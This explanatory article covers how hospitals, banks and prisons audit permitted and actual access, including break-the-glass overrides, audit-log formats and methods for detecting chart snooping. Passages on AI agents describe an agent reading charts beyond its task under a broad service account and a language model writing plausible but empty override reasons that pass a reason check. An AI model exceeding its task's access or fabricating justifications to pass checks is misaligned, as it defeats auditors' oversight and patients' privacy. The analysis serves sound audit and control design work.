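# How hospitals, banks and prisons audit what automated systems could access and did access

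## What an access audit asks, and which records can answer it

An access audit examines who could use the information in a computer system, who did use it, and on whose authority. Hospitals audit who opened a patient's chart, banks audit who entered and approved a payment, and prisons and jails audit who changed a custody record or a release date. Staff at these institutions share their systems with software that sends invoices, copies files overnight or matches payments to accounts. Some of that software now includes AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling software tools that read or change data in other systems. Each such request, for example a database query or a payment instruction, is a tool call.

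Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from early work on computers that many people used at once. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authority, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, a program or an agent. Authentication checks that a principal is the one it claims to be, usually with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines what that principal may do. The word covers both what an administrator permits in advance and whether the system allows a request when it arrives. Permissions differ by action, so a principal may be able to read a file but not change it.

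Authentication fails when a thief logs in with a stolen password, while authorization fails when an account has overly broad rights, which can do damage even if authentication works perfectly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, draws the same distinction for software, where knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may carry it out for this person or this task.

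Accountability also depends on each principal standing for one actor. If six clerks share a login, the system can identify the account but not the clerk who used it. The US rule on electronic health information therefore requires hospitals to give every user a unique name or number (*Technical safeguards*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). Software generally has its own accounts, called service accounts.

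### Three questions about one account

Suppose a hospital runs a billing program every night under a service account. Hospital policy allows the program to read the day's invoices. The technicians who installed it gave the account read access to the entire patient database, because that was quicker than listing the tables it needed. Last night the program opened 412 invoices and nothing else.

An auditor can ask three separate questions about that account, and the answers come from different places.

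| Question | Answer for the billing program | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| What should the account have been able to reach? (intended permission) | The day's invoices | Written policy, the approved access request, the assigned task |
| What would the systems have let it reach at that moment? (effective permission) | All invoices and every patient's chart | Permission settings, roles and group memberships as they stood that night |
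| What did it in fact read, change or send? (exercised access) | 412 invoices | The access log |

An access log records, in time order, who did what to which data. The billing program's log would hold the same 412 lines whether the account could open only invoices or every chart in the building. A reviewer who read only the log would find nothing wrong, and would miss that anyone who took over the account could read the charts.

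The log contains limited evidence about effective permission. A successful request proves that the account could reach that item, and a refused request proves that the system blocked that attempt, but neither is evidence about items that nobody requested. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and which individuals or objects it involved. All of these describe an event that took place. The catalogue mentions the access rule that the system applied as an optional addition, which would help an auditor see why a request succeeded but not which other requests would have succeeded.

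Excess permission of this sort can last for years because it causes nobody any trouble. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people soon notice when a system wrongly refuses access, but in normal use they may miss it when the system wrongly allows access. They gave this as a reason to start with no access and add permissions where someone can justify them.

Effective permission is also hard to establish from a glance at the settings. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of the question, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer it, an auditor must check whether O'Hara has access to the file, whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Suppose the technicians had closed the charts to the billing account but left it able to edit group memberships. The account could add itself to the ward nurses'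 group and then open a chart. If the auditor needs the answer for a night last March, administrators may also have changed the settings since then.

Intended permission has a different weakness, which is that people write it in prose, if they write it down at all. A nurse can follow the rule "Staff may open charts for treatment purposes", but no database can evaluate it unaided. People whose access is technically valid can therefore misuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in shared systems is that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user". When such a user looks up a neighbour's records, the exercised access is within effective permission but outside intended permission, and the log entry may look just like one for a patient under that user's care.

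### Three design principles

Saltzer had already listed design principles in 1974, based on experience with Multics, an early time-sharing system. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), that list had five principles, and the tutorial with Schroeder the following year expanded it to eight. Three of the eight underlie most of what hospitals, banks and prisons do to control access.

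Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the effective permissions the job requires. The usual argument for it is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. More important for an auditor, Saltzer and Schroeder add that if someone misuses a privilege, fewer programs could have been responsible, so there are fewer to examine.

Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when administrators are most tempted to bypass the checks. It requires a reliable way to identify where each request came from. Shortcuts such as reusing an earlier approval are suspect, because the system may keep admitting a user after an administrator has withdrawn permission. This principle matters for an audit because a log written at the point where access is checked covers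 only the requests that pass through it.

Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. Different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys, so that one accident, deception or dishonest employee is not enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham and give bank safe-deposit boxes and the launching of nuclear weapons as examples.

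They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but it deserves a careful look.

### Preventing an act and finding it afterwards

Controls are broadly either preventive, stopping an act before it happens as a locked file or a payment limit does, or detective, revealing it afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called relying on detection "compromise recording" and compared it to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage. They doubted the approach would suit computers, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including the internal records of the tampering.

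Official guidance prefers prevention where it is practical. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, emphasizes putting preventive controls first in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). But in some settings, refusing access could kill someone. NIST therefore includes an audited override among its controls for situations such as a threat to human life, and federal regulations (eCFR) require hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency. Hospitals often meet this need with break-the-glass access, an override that opens a restricted record at once and marks the access for later review, so misuse has to be detected afterward.

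Access logging is the main detective control in all three sectors. A single log rarely captures a whole action, since one act may pass through several systems. HHS (2017), the US health department, distinguishes audit logs, which record events, from audit trails, which combine the logs of applications, users and systems. An auditor needs the trail to reconstruct an action and the authority for it. Someone must also review the records, since an unread log may help a later investigation but will not prompt one. The hospital rule calls for mechanisms that "record and examine" activity, and NIST has a separate control for reviewing records and reporting the findings.

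Privileged access management means securing the accounts that can change systems, other accounts or the logs themselves, lending them out for limited periods and recording their use. These accounts need separate treatment because they put the evidence at risk as well as the data. An administrator may be able to widen a permission, use it, narrow it again and delete the log entries. Several NIST controls call for organizations to restrict privileged accounts to named people or roles, make administrators use ordinary accounts for ordinary work, review periodically whether each person still needs the privileges, and log each use of a privileged function. Another calls for them to analyse the full text of privileged commands on a separate system that the administrators cannot reach.

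Separation of duties requires two or more principals for a sensitive act, so that none can complete it alone. It is largely preventive. It applies the principle of the two-key lock to how an organization assigns work, because the lock offers no protection if one employee holds both keys. NIST describes the aim as reducing the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so two people who conspire can still get around the rule. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems. For example, a clerk might enter a supplier's bill in one application and approve the payment in another, and neither application would detect the conflict. The NIST catalogue also separates running the access controls from running the audit, since a person who does both can grant a permission and then hide its use.

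### Why hospitals, banks and prisons differ

All three sectors use all three controls but emphasize different ones. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and denial of use. Their examples of systems needing protection already included medical records, credit bureaus and law enforcement databases.

Hospitals worry most about improper reading of records, since the harm cannot be undone once a curious colleague has seen a diagnosis. But a hospital cannot easily confine each nurse to a short list of patients, because patients move between wards and emergencies are unpredictable. Effective permission therefore tends to be wide, and hospitals rely heavily on examining exercised access afterwards.

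A bank also holds confidential information, but it typically loses money by acting on a false payment instruction. A payment has an amount, a recipient and a definite moment of release, so the bank can hold it until a second person approves it. An auditor mainly needs the record that links the payment to the people who entered and approved it.

In prisons and jails, the main concern is an improper change to a person's status. An error in a recorded release date, for example, can keep someone locked up too long or free someone too early. To judge a change, an auditor needs the old value, the new value and the court order or other document behind it. A list of who opened the file would be of little use, because the person who made the change may have been authorized to edit the field and simply miscalculated.

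These are differences of emphasis. A hospital must also protect health information from improper change or destruction, which the eCFR text covers in a separate standard.

### Scheduled programs and AI agents

The billing program in the earlier example is a scheduled program. Its programmers fixed its steps in advance, and it repeats them every night on new data. If an auditor finds that its account can open every chart, that is a real fault, but the auditor can read the code to confirm that the program never opens one. The excess permission goes unused unless someone alters the program, exploits a flaw in it or steals the account.

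An AI agent chooses its tool calls as it works. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes a typical sequence in which the agent takes in instructions, fetches further material based on them, processes what it finds, perhaps takes an action, and returns a response. The agent may go back for more tools and data several times before it finishes, so what it reads in one step can affect what it does in the next. Surapani and colleagues contrast this with a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against predefined resources. They also note that an agent's access can grow without any change to its code. An agent that an institution approved for reading a calendar may later gain access to email or payments because someone connected another tool.

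Suppose the hospital replaces its billing program with an agent that uses the same service account, and asks it to resolve a disputed invoice. The agent opens the patient's chart to check whether the procedure on the invoice took place. The log shows that the billing account read a chart, and the permission settings show that it had permission to. Whether it should have depends on what the task included, which nobody may have decided beforehand. A human clerk might have made the same choice, but an auditor could ask the clerk's supervisor what the job normally involves.

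Auditors can no longer tell from the code which records the agent will request. A year of clean logs is also weaker evidence of what it will do next, because a different invoice may lead to different calls. The agent might plausibly do anything its effective permissions allow, so an unnecessary permission that posed little risk with the scheduled program becomes a real risk. Least privilege is the natural remedy, but it requires someone to specify what access the job needs. Booth and colleagues ask the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable when an institution deploys it.

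The difference between scheduled programs and agents is partly one of degree. Scheduled programs also contain bugs and respond to their inputs, and if an institution confines an agent to two tools and a single invoice, its behaviour is not much harder to bound than an ordinary program's. Surapani and colleagues argue for putting the boundary outside the model in any case. In their account, an agent's choice of tool is only a proposal, and a separate mechanism must decide whether to authorize it.

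Existing rules cover agents in general terms. The hospital regulation limits access to "persons or software programs" with granted rights, and NIST applies least privilege to processes that act on behalf of users. NIST is still developing more specific guidance through *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project to adapt the catalogue to AI. The project was renamed to follow a September 2026 executive order on federal terminology. NIST plans separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but in October 2026 the project page had only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, with no draft for either kind of agent system.

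## How hospitals record who opened a patient's chart

It is hard for a hospital to limit each employee to a short list of patients. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, examined four months of logs from the neonatal intensive care unit of a large American academic hospital. The logs covered 382 patients, whose charts 3,303 employees had worked in, about one in seven of all the health workers in the hospital's record system. They included nurses, doctors, respiratory therapists and support staff, and several of them were often in the same chart at once. An administrator who tried to list in advance who would need each chart would almost certainly have left some of them out.

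Doctors who cannot see a patient's record may get a diagnosis wrong or have to repeat an examination, as Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle point out in *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, describes care as often too unpredictable to fit strict rules.

An alternative is to let people exceed their permissions and reverse the effects later. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) traces this idea to Povey, who argued that no set of rules can anticipate every request an organization will have to handle. Hospitals can reverse a wrong change to a dose, but they cannot undo someone reading a chart, so for reading they depend on the log.

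Access is wide partly because of medical need and partly because of how managers grant it. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, describes tests at four large hospital trusts in spring 2014. Managers mostly granted permissions by role, with little thought about what each employee needed. In one Oslo department, a nurse could open the charts of patients outside the usual group by entering a reason, but neither the nurse nor the nurse's two superiors knew this. Norway's health ministry replied that wide access is acceptable only with good logging and working checks.

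### From login to log entry

A chart view begins when, for example, a nurse logs in with a user name and password. The system authenticates the nurse and looks up their role and ward, which determine their permissions. The nurse then searches for a patient. At the Norwegian trusts, the chart opened at once if the patient was in active treatment and the nurse's role and ward gave access. For other patients, the nurse had to enter a reason first, if the system allowed access at all.

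When the chart opens, the system writes an entry in the log, and it adds more as the nurse moves around the chart. Li and colleagues published sample entries from Epic, a widely used American record system. These four come from a single eight-minute stretch:

| Time | User | Patient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5/2020 2:14:25 | A | 1 | Flowsheets data saved |
| 4/5/2020 2:15:00 | A | 1 | Chart review encounters tab selected |
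| 4/5/2020 2:18:23 | A | 1 | Chart review other orders tab selected |
| 4/5/2020 2:22:23 | A | 1 | Chart review medications tab selected |

The neonatal unit's log had 2,840,249 such entries, about 7,400 per patient, covering some 650 kinds of action.

The last entry shows that user A selected the medications tab, but not which medicines were on the screen, whether A read them, or whether A was caring for the patient. The gap of more than three minutes after the second entry could mean that A was reading closely or had walked away. Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, warn that logs can overstate activity when a doctor leaves a session open to see a patient, and understate it when a doctor has several windows open.

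The Norwegian systems also logged the type of document, any reason the user entered, and the access right the user relied on. This access right is similar to the access rule that NIST lists as an optional addition to an audit record.

### Formats that can name several principals

Hospitals run many systems besides the main patient record, and standards bodies have defined common formats so that auditors can compare their logs. One format comes from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative that works out how health systems should use existing standards together. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* (Al-Issa, Ottom and Tamrawi, 2019) lists questions that auditors should be able to answer from an IHE audit trail: which patients' records a given user opened, which users opened a given patient's record, and which logins failed.

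The standards organization HL7 built on the IHE profile in FHIR, its standard for exchanging health data. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines the FHIR version of a log entry. It uses the word "agent" for any person, organization, device or program that may bear responsibility for an event, which is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called a principal. These are the fields that matter most for an access audit:

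| Question | AuditEvent field | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | agent.who | Yes, at least one |
| Did this principal start the event? | agent.requestor | No |
| Which policy or security token allowed it? | agent.policy | No |
| For what purpose? | authorization | No |
| Under which order, care plan or task? | basedOn | No |
| Whose data? | patient | No |
| Which records, or what search? | entity.what, entity.query | No |
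| Which system reported the event? | source.observer | Yes |

Apart from the two fields marked as required, an entry needs only a code for the type of event and the time the system recorded it. An entry with only these fields would be valid but less useful than one of Epic's four-column rows, because it would not identify the patient. The format's benefit therefore depends on how many optional fields a hospital's systems fill in.

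When a doctor uses a phone app to fetch laboratory results, a full audit entry can list the doctor and the app separately and mark the doctor as the one who started the request. HL7 also expects each system involved to write its own entry, so a single request normally produces several. An auditor can investigate if the server's log has an entry for the request but the app's log does not, or if the two entries conflict.

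Programs such as the app often prove their authority with a token, a digital pass that an identity system issues. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* requires entries for OAuth tokens, a common kind, to include the token's ID. A similar IHE pattern for SAML tokens, another kind, also has places for the issuer and the purpose of use. An auditor can use the ID to look up what that token permitted, if the issuer kept a record of it.

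A list of principals does not by itself show who was acting for whom. HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* includes an "on behalf of" field for AuditEvent, but the field is an experimental draft and may change. It can point to a person, a care team or an organization, but not to a device, which is how AuditEvent would normally represent software. An entry could therefore use the field to record that a program acted for a doctor, but not that it acted for another program.

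FHIR has a separate type of record, called Provenance, that describes how a piece of data came to be in its current state. It is also the better-established way to record delegation. In one HL7 example, a brother updates a patient's personal details on behalf of his sister, and the record names both of them. HL7 also requires references in these records to be unambiguous and to include a version number where versions matter, as they may for software whose behaviour changes with an update. A system produces a Provenance record when it creates or changes data, so viewing a chart would normally leave an AuditEvent entry but no Provenance record.

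### How the emergency override works

The details of break-the-glass access vary, but a typical sequence is:

1. The clinician tries to open a chart, and the system finds that the clinician has no ordinary permission or that the chart has extra protection.
2. The system warns that the clinician is about to override patient security, and that it will log everything the clinician does next as an exception.
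3. The clinician enters a user name and password again and gives a reason.
4. The chart opens.
5. A security or compliance employee reviews the access later.

Preuveneers and Joosen published a sample screen that shows the warning and the repeated login. The repeated login helps link the override to a person even if somebody else left the session open. Henry (2025) describes the later review in *Myth or fact?*, an article for the American Medical Association.

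An override can open more than one chart. An HL7 model of what record systems should be able to do lists overrides for a single laboratory result, one patient, every patient in a login session, and emergency access for all users at a site. A reason given for one patient is good evidence about that patient, but would explain little about the other charts someone opened in the same session.

Local settings determine whether the warning appears. *Epic's Break the Glass function* (Alley, 2023) describes the rules at Salem Health, a hospital system in Oregon. The warning appears for patients marked confidential and for patients who work at Salem Health. It does not appear if the user is on the patient's treatment team, is the patient's primary care doctor, or has logged in to a department where the patient has an appointment within 30 days before or after. Nor does it appear if the user's workstation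 is in the department currently seeing the patient. For a confidential patient, a user who has already given a reason does not see the warning again for seven days. An auditor therefore could not conclude from a missing override that the user was treating the patient, because the user might only have been at a workstation in the department seeing the patient.

### When the exception becomes routine

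An override mark helps reviewers find suspicious access only if overrides are fairly rare. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a hospital record system with extensive use of exceptions and concluded that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had used self-authorization, opening about half of roughly 100,000 patient records that way.

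The 2014 audit helps to explain how overrides could become so common, although it did not count them. The four Norwegian trusts used three levels of access, and staff had to give a reason to use the second or third. Normal access covered patients in active treatment. The second level covered patients who had not yet arrived, were in another department or had gone home. The third, emergency access, covered all patients in physical medicine, psychiatry and addiction care. Staff therefore had to give a reason even for ordinary work such as preparing for an admission or following up after a discharge.

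Employees chose their reason for opening a chart from a fixed list that they said did not fit their work well, and every system accepted any word or character instead. The auditors concluded that the trusts had little basis for checking whether the stated need was real.

An override could also give other staff access to the chart. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee used the second level to open a chart, other staff could open it through normal access for 24 hours. They did not need to give a reason, and their log entries would presumably have looked like routine care. The override at Oslo University Hospital lasted one hour.

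*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated the review of overrides for a large hospital and found that checking every entry was unfeasible and that checking even a few percent was a very large job. Some of those entries would have been of little interest. In *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?*, an interview study in Switzerland, one clinician gave expert advice and emergencies as examples of acceptable reasons for an override. Advising another department is everyday hospital work, so an override for that purpose would not stand out.

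The American Medical Association opposes applying the override to the charts of all hospital employees. According to Henry, it believes that the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients, and that the privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, does not require them. The association represents doctors and campaigns against administrative burdens, so it has an interest in fewer prompts. The Norwegian evidence also favors fewer prompts, because a warning that staff see every day produces too many flagged entries for anyone to check. But with fewer flagged entries, the hospital must look for more of the misuse among ordinary log entries.

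### The duties to record and to review

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity (section 164.312(b)) and to have procedures for regularly reviewing the resulting records, such as audit logs and access reports (section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)). The rule does not list the fields that a log entry must contain, and it leaves hospitals to decide how often to review the records. A hospital can meet the first requirement and still fail the second, and US regulators have reached settlements with hospital systems, including Memorial and BayCare in Florida, over failures to review activity.

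According to Huilgol and colleagues, the logging requirement dates to 2005, before a 2009 law led to the broad adoption of electronic records. In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule that would make most of the current rule's optional safeguards compulsory and require more than a password to log in, with limited exceptions. HHS has since moved the date for final action to July 2027, so hospitals are still subject to the current rule.

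In Sweden, all care providers must log activity in systems that handle patient data and systematically review the logs, according to IMY's *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from the privacy authority based on the Patient Data Act. Norwegian law gives patients the right to a copy of the access log for their own record. Helsenorge's *Patient records*, a page on Norway's public health portal, tells patients that they can see online which hospital employees have opened their records. A patient may recognize the name of a neighbour or former partner when a hospital reviewer would not.

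Hospitals may not carry out a written duty to check their logs. All four Norwegian trusts told the auditors that their own methods for checking logs were unsuited to detecting snooping. Oslo University Hospital alone had more than 100 million chart lookups a year.

### Where the record is thin

The user column in a log is reliable only if people use only their own logins. In three of the four Oslo departments the auditors tested, employees said colleagues had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. One department in Bergen reported that this had happened several times before a reorganization in 2013. *Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance on access control, says login should ensure that the log identifies the actual person who had access. Only one of the four trusts, St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, required a personal ID card as well as a password. Even with a card, the log names the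 wrong person if a nurse leaves a ward computer logged in and a colleague uses it.

Staff can also learn a lot about a patient without opening the chart. In hospitals that used the DIPS record system, employees could see all of a patient's admissions, outpatient visits and referrals, and the referrals sometimes included diagnoses. A log that covered only chart openings would not show this, so an auditor must find out whether the system also logs when staff view lists and search results.

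A single report can reveal the data of thousands of people. If an analyst runs a report on 5,000 patients with diabetes, the system might write one entry per patient or one entry for the whole report. The patient field of an AuditEvent entry holds only one patient, but the entry can list any number of data items and can include the analyst's search. If the hospital kept only the search, an auditor would have to rerun it on the data as they were on the day of the report to find out whether a particular patient was included. If the analyst exports the results to a spreadsheet, the record system cannot log who opens the spreadsheet afterwards.

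An audit log may not identify the person behind an automatic transfer between systems. When a laboratory system requests data from the main record every few minutes, the main record may log only the service account that made the connection. According to Medplum's documentation, which reproduces HL7's definitions, the audit system in a transfer between machines may have the reason for an event but not the identity of whoever caused it. If a clinician was involved, their name may be only in the laboratory system's log. An auditor would need a shared request number or closely matching times to connect the two logs.

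### AI features that read charts

An AI feature inside a record system raises several of these difficulties at once. Suppose a doctor clicks a button and a language model reads 60 old notes to write a one-page summary. The hospital's systems could log this in at least three ways using HL7's format.

A hospital could log an AI feature's reading of a chart under the name of the doctor who requested it. This would show who was responsible, but an auditor might see the doctor apparently opening 60 notes in a few seconds and could not tell which ones the doctor had personally looked at. The hospital could instead log the reading under a service account belonging to the AI feature, which would distinguish the software's reading from the doctor's but would not show which doctor had asked for it. Or it could name both the doctor and the software in the same entry and mark the doctor as the requester.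 The third option gives an auditor the most information, especially if the entry also lists the notes the model received. An entry with only "summary generated" would not show whether the model had read an old psychiatric note.

The standard does not specify which of these a hospital gets. The principal in an AuditEvent entry may be a practitioner or a device, and the field that shows who made the request is optional. Vendors also publish their own versions of the format. The *Implementation Guide* from athenahealth, an American record vendor, includes one for AuditEvent. A hospital that buys an AI feature therefore needs to ask whose name appears in the log when the feature reads a chart, and whether the log lists each document or only the finished summary.

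The choice of account also affects whether the break-the-glass warning appears. Under Salem Health's rules, a doctor on the treatment team does not see the warning, so an AI agent working through that doctor's account would probably not get it either, even for documents unrelated to its task. If the agent had its own account and got the warning, it would have to supply a reason. A language model can write a specific and plausible reason every time. That reason would pass a check designed to reject single characters, but it would be no better evidence than a single character that the agent needed the chart.

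## How improper access is found among millions of log entries

From April 2011 to April 2012, somebody used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctors' office to open patient records at Memorial Healthcare System in Florida every day. Memorial, which runs six hospitals, did not notice the access, which affected 80,000 people. It paid $5.5 million to settle the case. According to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017), Memorial had access policies but no working procedure for reviewing and ending users' access rights. It also did not regularly review its activity records, although several of its risk analyses between 2007 and 2012 had identified this risk.

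A later case at BayCare, also in Florida, came to light only because a patient complained to regulators in October 2018. She said a stranger had contacted her with photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. HHS (2025) traced the access to the login of a former non-clinical employee of a doctors' practice, which could use BayCare's records because the two shared patients. BayCare settled in May 2025, paying $800,000 and accepting two years of monitoring. The potential violations again included a failure to review activity records regularly.

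Memorial could have found its intruder by regularly comparing active logins with the practice's staff list, without judging whether any chart view was proper. The former employee was no longer supposed to have access, but the login still worked. Most snooping is harder to find because the employee still works at the hospital and has a valid login.

### Complaints, watch lists, rules and baselines

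The simplest method is to wait for a patient to complain, then list everyone who opened that patient's chart and ask their managers why. Checking one chart is manageable, but the patient must first suspect something. Even patients who can see the list may misjudge it. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, point out that a patient probably knows the name of their own doctor but not that of the intake nurse or the radiologist who read the x-ray.

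Hospitals also keep watch lists of well-known patients, whose charts many people are tempted to open, and check every access to those charts. In 2008, for example, hospital employees improperly opened the singer Britney Spears's record. A watch list works well for these few charts but doesn't protect other patients.

Auditors can also use rules to find improper access to ordinary patients' records. Typical rules raise an alert when an employee opens the chart of a co-worker, neighbour or relative, according to *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019). Software could check for a shared surname or home address. Many alerts will be for legitimate access, since employees sometimes treat co-workers and neighbours. Auditors review only some of the alerts, and *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) warns that a snooper who can guess which ones they review first may choose a kind of access they rarely check.

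Instead of applying fixed rules, anomaly detection software learns how employees normally use records and flags departures from that pattern. One method scores each employee by how much their access differs from that of colleagues who open similar charts. Fabbri and LeFevre consider this method poorly suited to catching an employee who usually behaves well but looks up a celebrity once.

Baselines also take a lot of work to maintain. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, notes that each person's normal behaviour shifts over time, so analysts must keep adjusting the model, and that a model trained at one organization rarely suits another. In a hospital, residents and medical students may change departments as often as once a week. A reviewer needs to know an employee's role and current task to tell malicious access from merely unusual access, but the log often omits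 this information. According to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, researchers have rarely tested such methods on real audit logs, so it is unclear how well they work in practice.

### Finding a reason for each access

Fabbri and LeFevre instead looked for a legitimate reason for every access and left only the unexplained ones for review. They assumed that hospital databases usually contain the reason outside the log. For example, if a patient, Alice, had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointments table explains why he opened her chart.

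They define an explanation as a path through the database that starts at the patient in a log entry and ends at the user in the same entry. Each column of each table is a point on the map. Two points are connected if they are in the same table or if the query compares them. The path must pass through every table in the query and may not use any connection twice. A query that meets these conditions is an explanation template, since it can account for many accesses by many people. A template for appointments could look like this:

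```
SELECT Log.EntryID, Appointments.Date
FROM Log JOIN Appointments
  ON Appointments.Patient = Log.Patient
 AND Appointments.Doctor = Log.User
```

The query takes the patient from a log entry, finds the doctors listed in that patient's appointments, and checks whether one of them is the user who opened the chart. If so, the system can show a sentence such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave on January 1". An appointment with another doctor is not enough on its own, because it doesn't connect Alice to Dr. Dave.

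Longer paths cover less direct reasons. Bob had an appointment with Dr. Mike, who works in pediatrics with Dr. Dave, so Dr. Dave's access to Bob's chart has an explanation too. A template can also use the log itself, accepting an access if the same user had opened the same chart before. This template must also check the dates, so that a later access cannot explain an earlier one.

An administrator could write the templates by hand but is unlikely to know every reason for opening a chart, so Fabbri and LeFevre developed an algorithm to propose them. It starts at the patient column and extends the path one step at a time. After each step it counts the log entries the path still covers and drops the path if they fall below a set share (1% in their test). This never discards a template that meets the minimum, because an extra step can only reduce the number of entries covered. Paths that reach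 the user column become candidates for the administrator to review. A faster version builds paths from both ends and joins them in the middle. From six days of data the algorithm produced 277 templates, few enough for a person to check, and 253 of them also appeared in each of three single-day samples.

Appointments in the database usually name a doctor but not the nurse who works with that doctor, so Fabbri and LeFevre inferred working groups from the log. If *n* people opened a patient's chart, the strength of the connection between each pair of them rose by 1/*n*². It rose by 1/4 if only two people had opened the chart, and by 1/100 if ten had. A clustering algorithm then gathered strongly connected staff into groups. One group contained cancer center staff, and another contained psychiatric staff and the medical students on rotation there that week.

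### The test at the University of Michigan

The test used a week of log entries from the University of Michigan Health System, without names. The log held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The share with an explanation depended greatly on what the researchers counted:

| Accesses | Templates | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All, whole week | Appointment, visit or document with that user, or repeat access | 90% |
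| All, day seven | The same, plus working groups | Over 94% |
| First accesses, whole week | Appointment, visit or document with that user | 11% |
| First accesses, day seven | Shortest mined templates | 34% |
| First accesses, day seven | Longer mined templates, with working groups | 73% |

The 94% figure depends on repeat accesses, which made up most of the log. Once an employee has opened a chart, the repeat template explains every later time that employee opens it, whatever the reason for the first. First accesses are a harder test, and the mined templates left 27% of them unexplained.

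Much of that remainder was probably legitimate. The researchers had appointment data only for the weeks around the log, and about a quarter of first accesses concerned patients with no recorded appointment, visit or document. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anesthesiology and the nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. Fabbri and Lefevre later added diagnoses to the system so that the compliance officer would have fewer accesses to check by hand (*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, 2013).

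The method can also make the opposite error and find an innocent explanation for an improper access. To measure how often this happens, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. With broad working groups and data on appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the first accesses that received an explanation were real. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the figure dropped to 66%, so about a third of the explained accesses were fake. The added records explained more accesses but also made chance connections more likely. The test probably understates how much real misuse the method would miss, because actual snooping is not random. For example, a nurse who looks up a colleague treated on the same ward may belong to a working group with the colleague's doctor, which would give the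 access an innocent explanation.

### Why a good filter still leaves too much to read

Suppose a hospital's log grows by four million entries a week and the filter explains 94% of them, leaving 240,000 unexplained. The true rate of improper access is unknown, but assume it is one in 10,000, or 400 a week, and that the filter explains none of them. A reviewer would find one improper access for every 600 unexplained entries, compared with one for every 10,000 entries without the filter. Even with the filter, at one minute per entry, the review would take 4,000 hours a week, or full-time work for 100 people.

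The same arithmetic applies to any detector. If a share *p* of accesses is improper, and the detector flags a share *d* of the improper ones and a share *f* of the proper ones, then the share of flags that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the false-alarm rate *f* largely determines the workload. Halving *f* nearly halves the number of flags. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% catches more misuse but hardly changes the number of entries a reviewer must read.

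Hospitals can cut the number of reviews by checking each pair of employee and patient once, instead of every log entry. Michigan's 4.5 million accesses involved only about 500,000 such pairs. The work doesn't fall in proportion, because repeat accesses no longer count as explained. If 27% of the pairs lacked an explanation, as on day seven, 135,000 would remain. A reviewer would still have to rank them, perhaps starting with those that also match a rule, such as one that flags a shared home address.

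### Warning staff on the same night

Hospitals can also try to reduce improper access. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, report a trial at a large academic medical center from January to July 2018. The center's monitoring system identified 444 employees who had opened the chart of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to see. On the night of the access, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital knew of no work reason for it and that opening charts without authorization violates patients' privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

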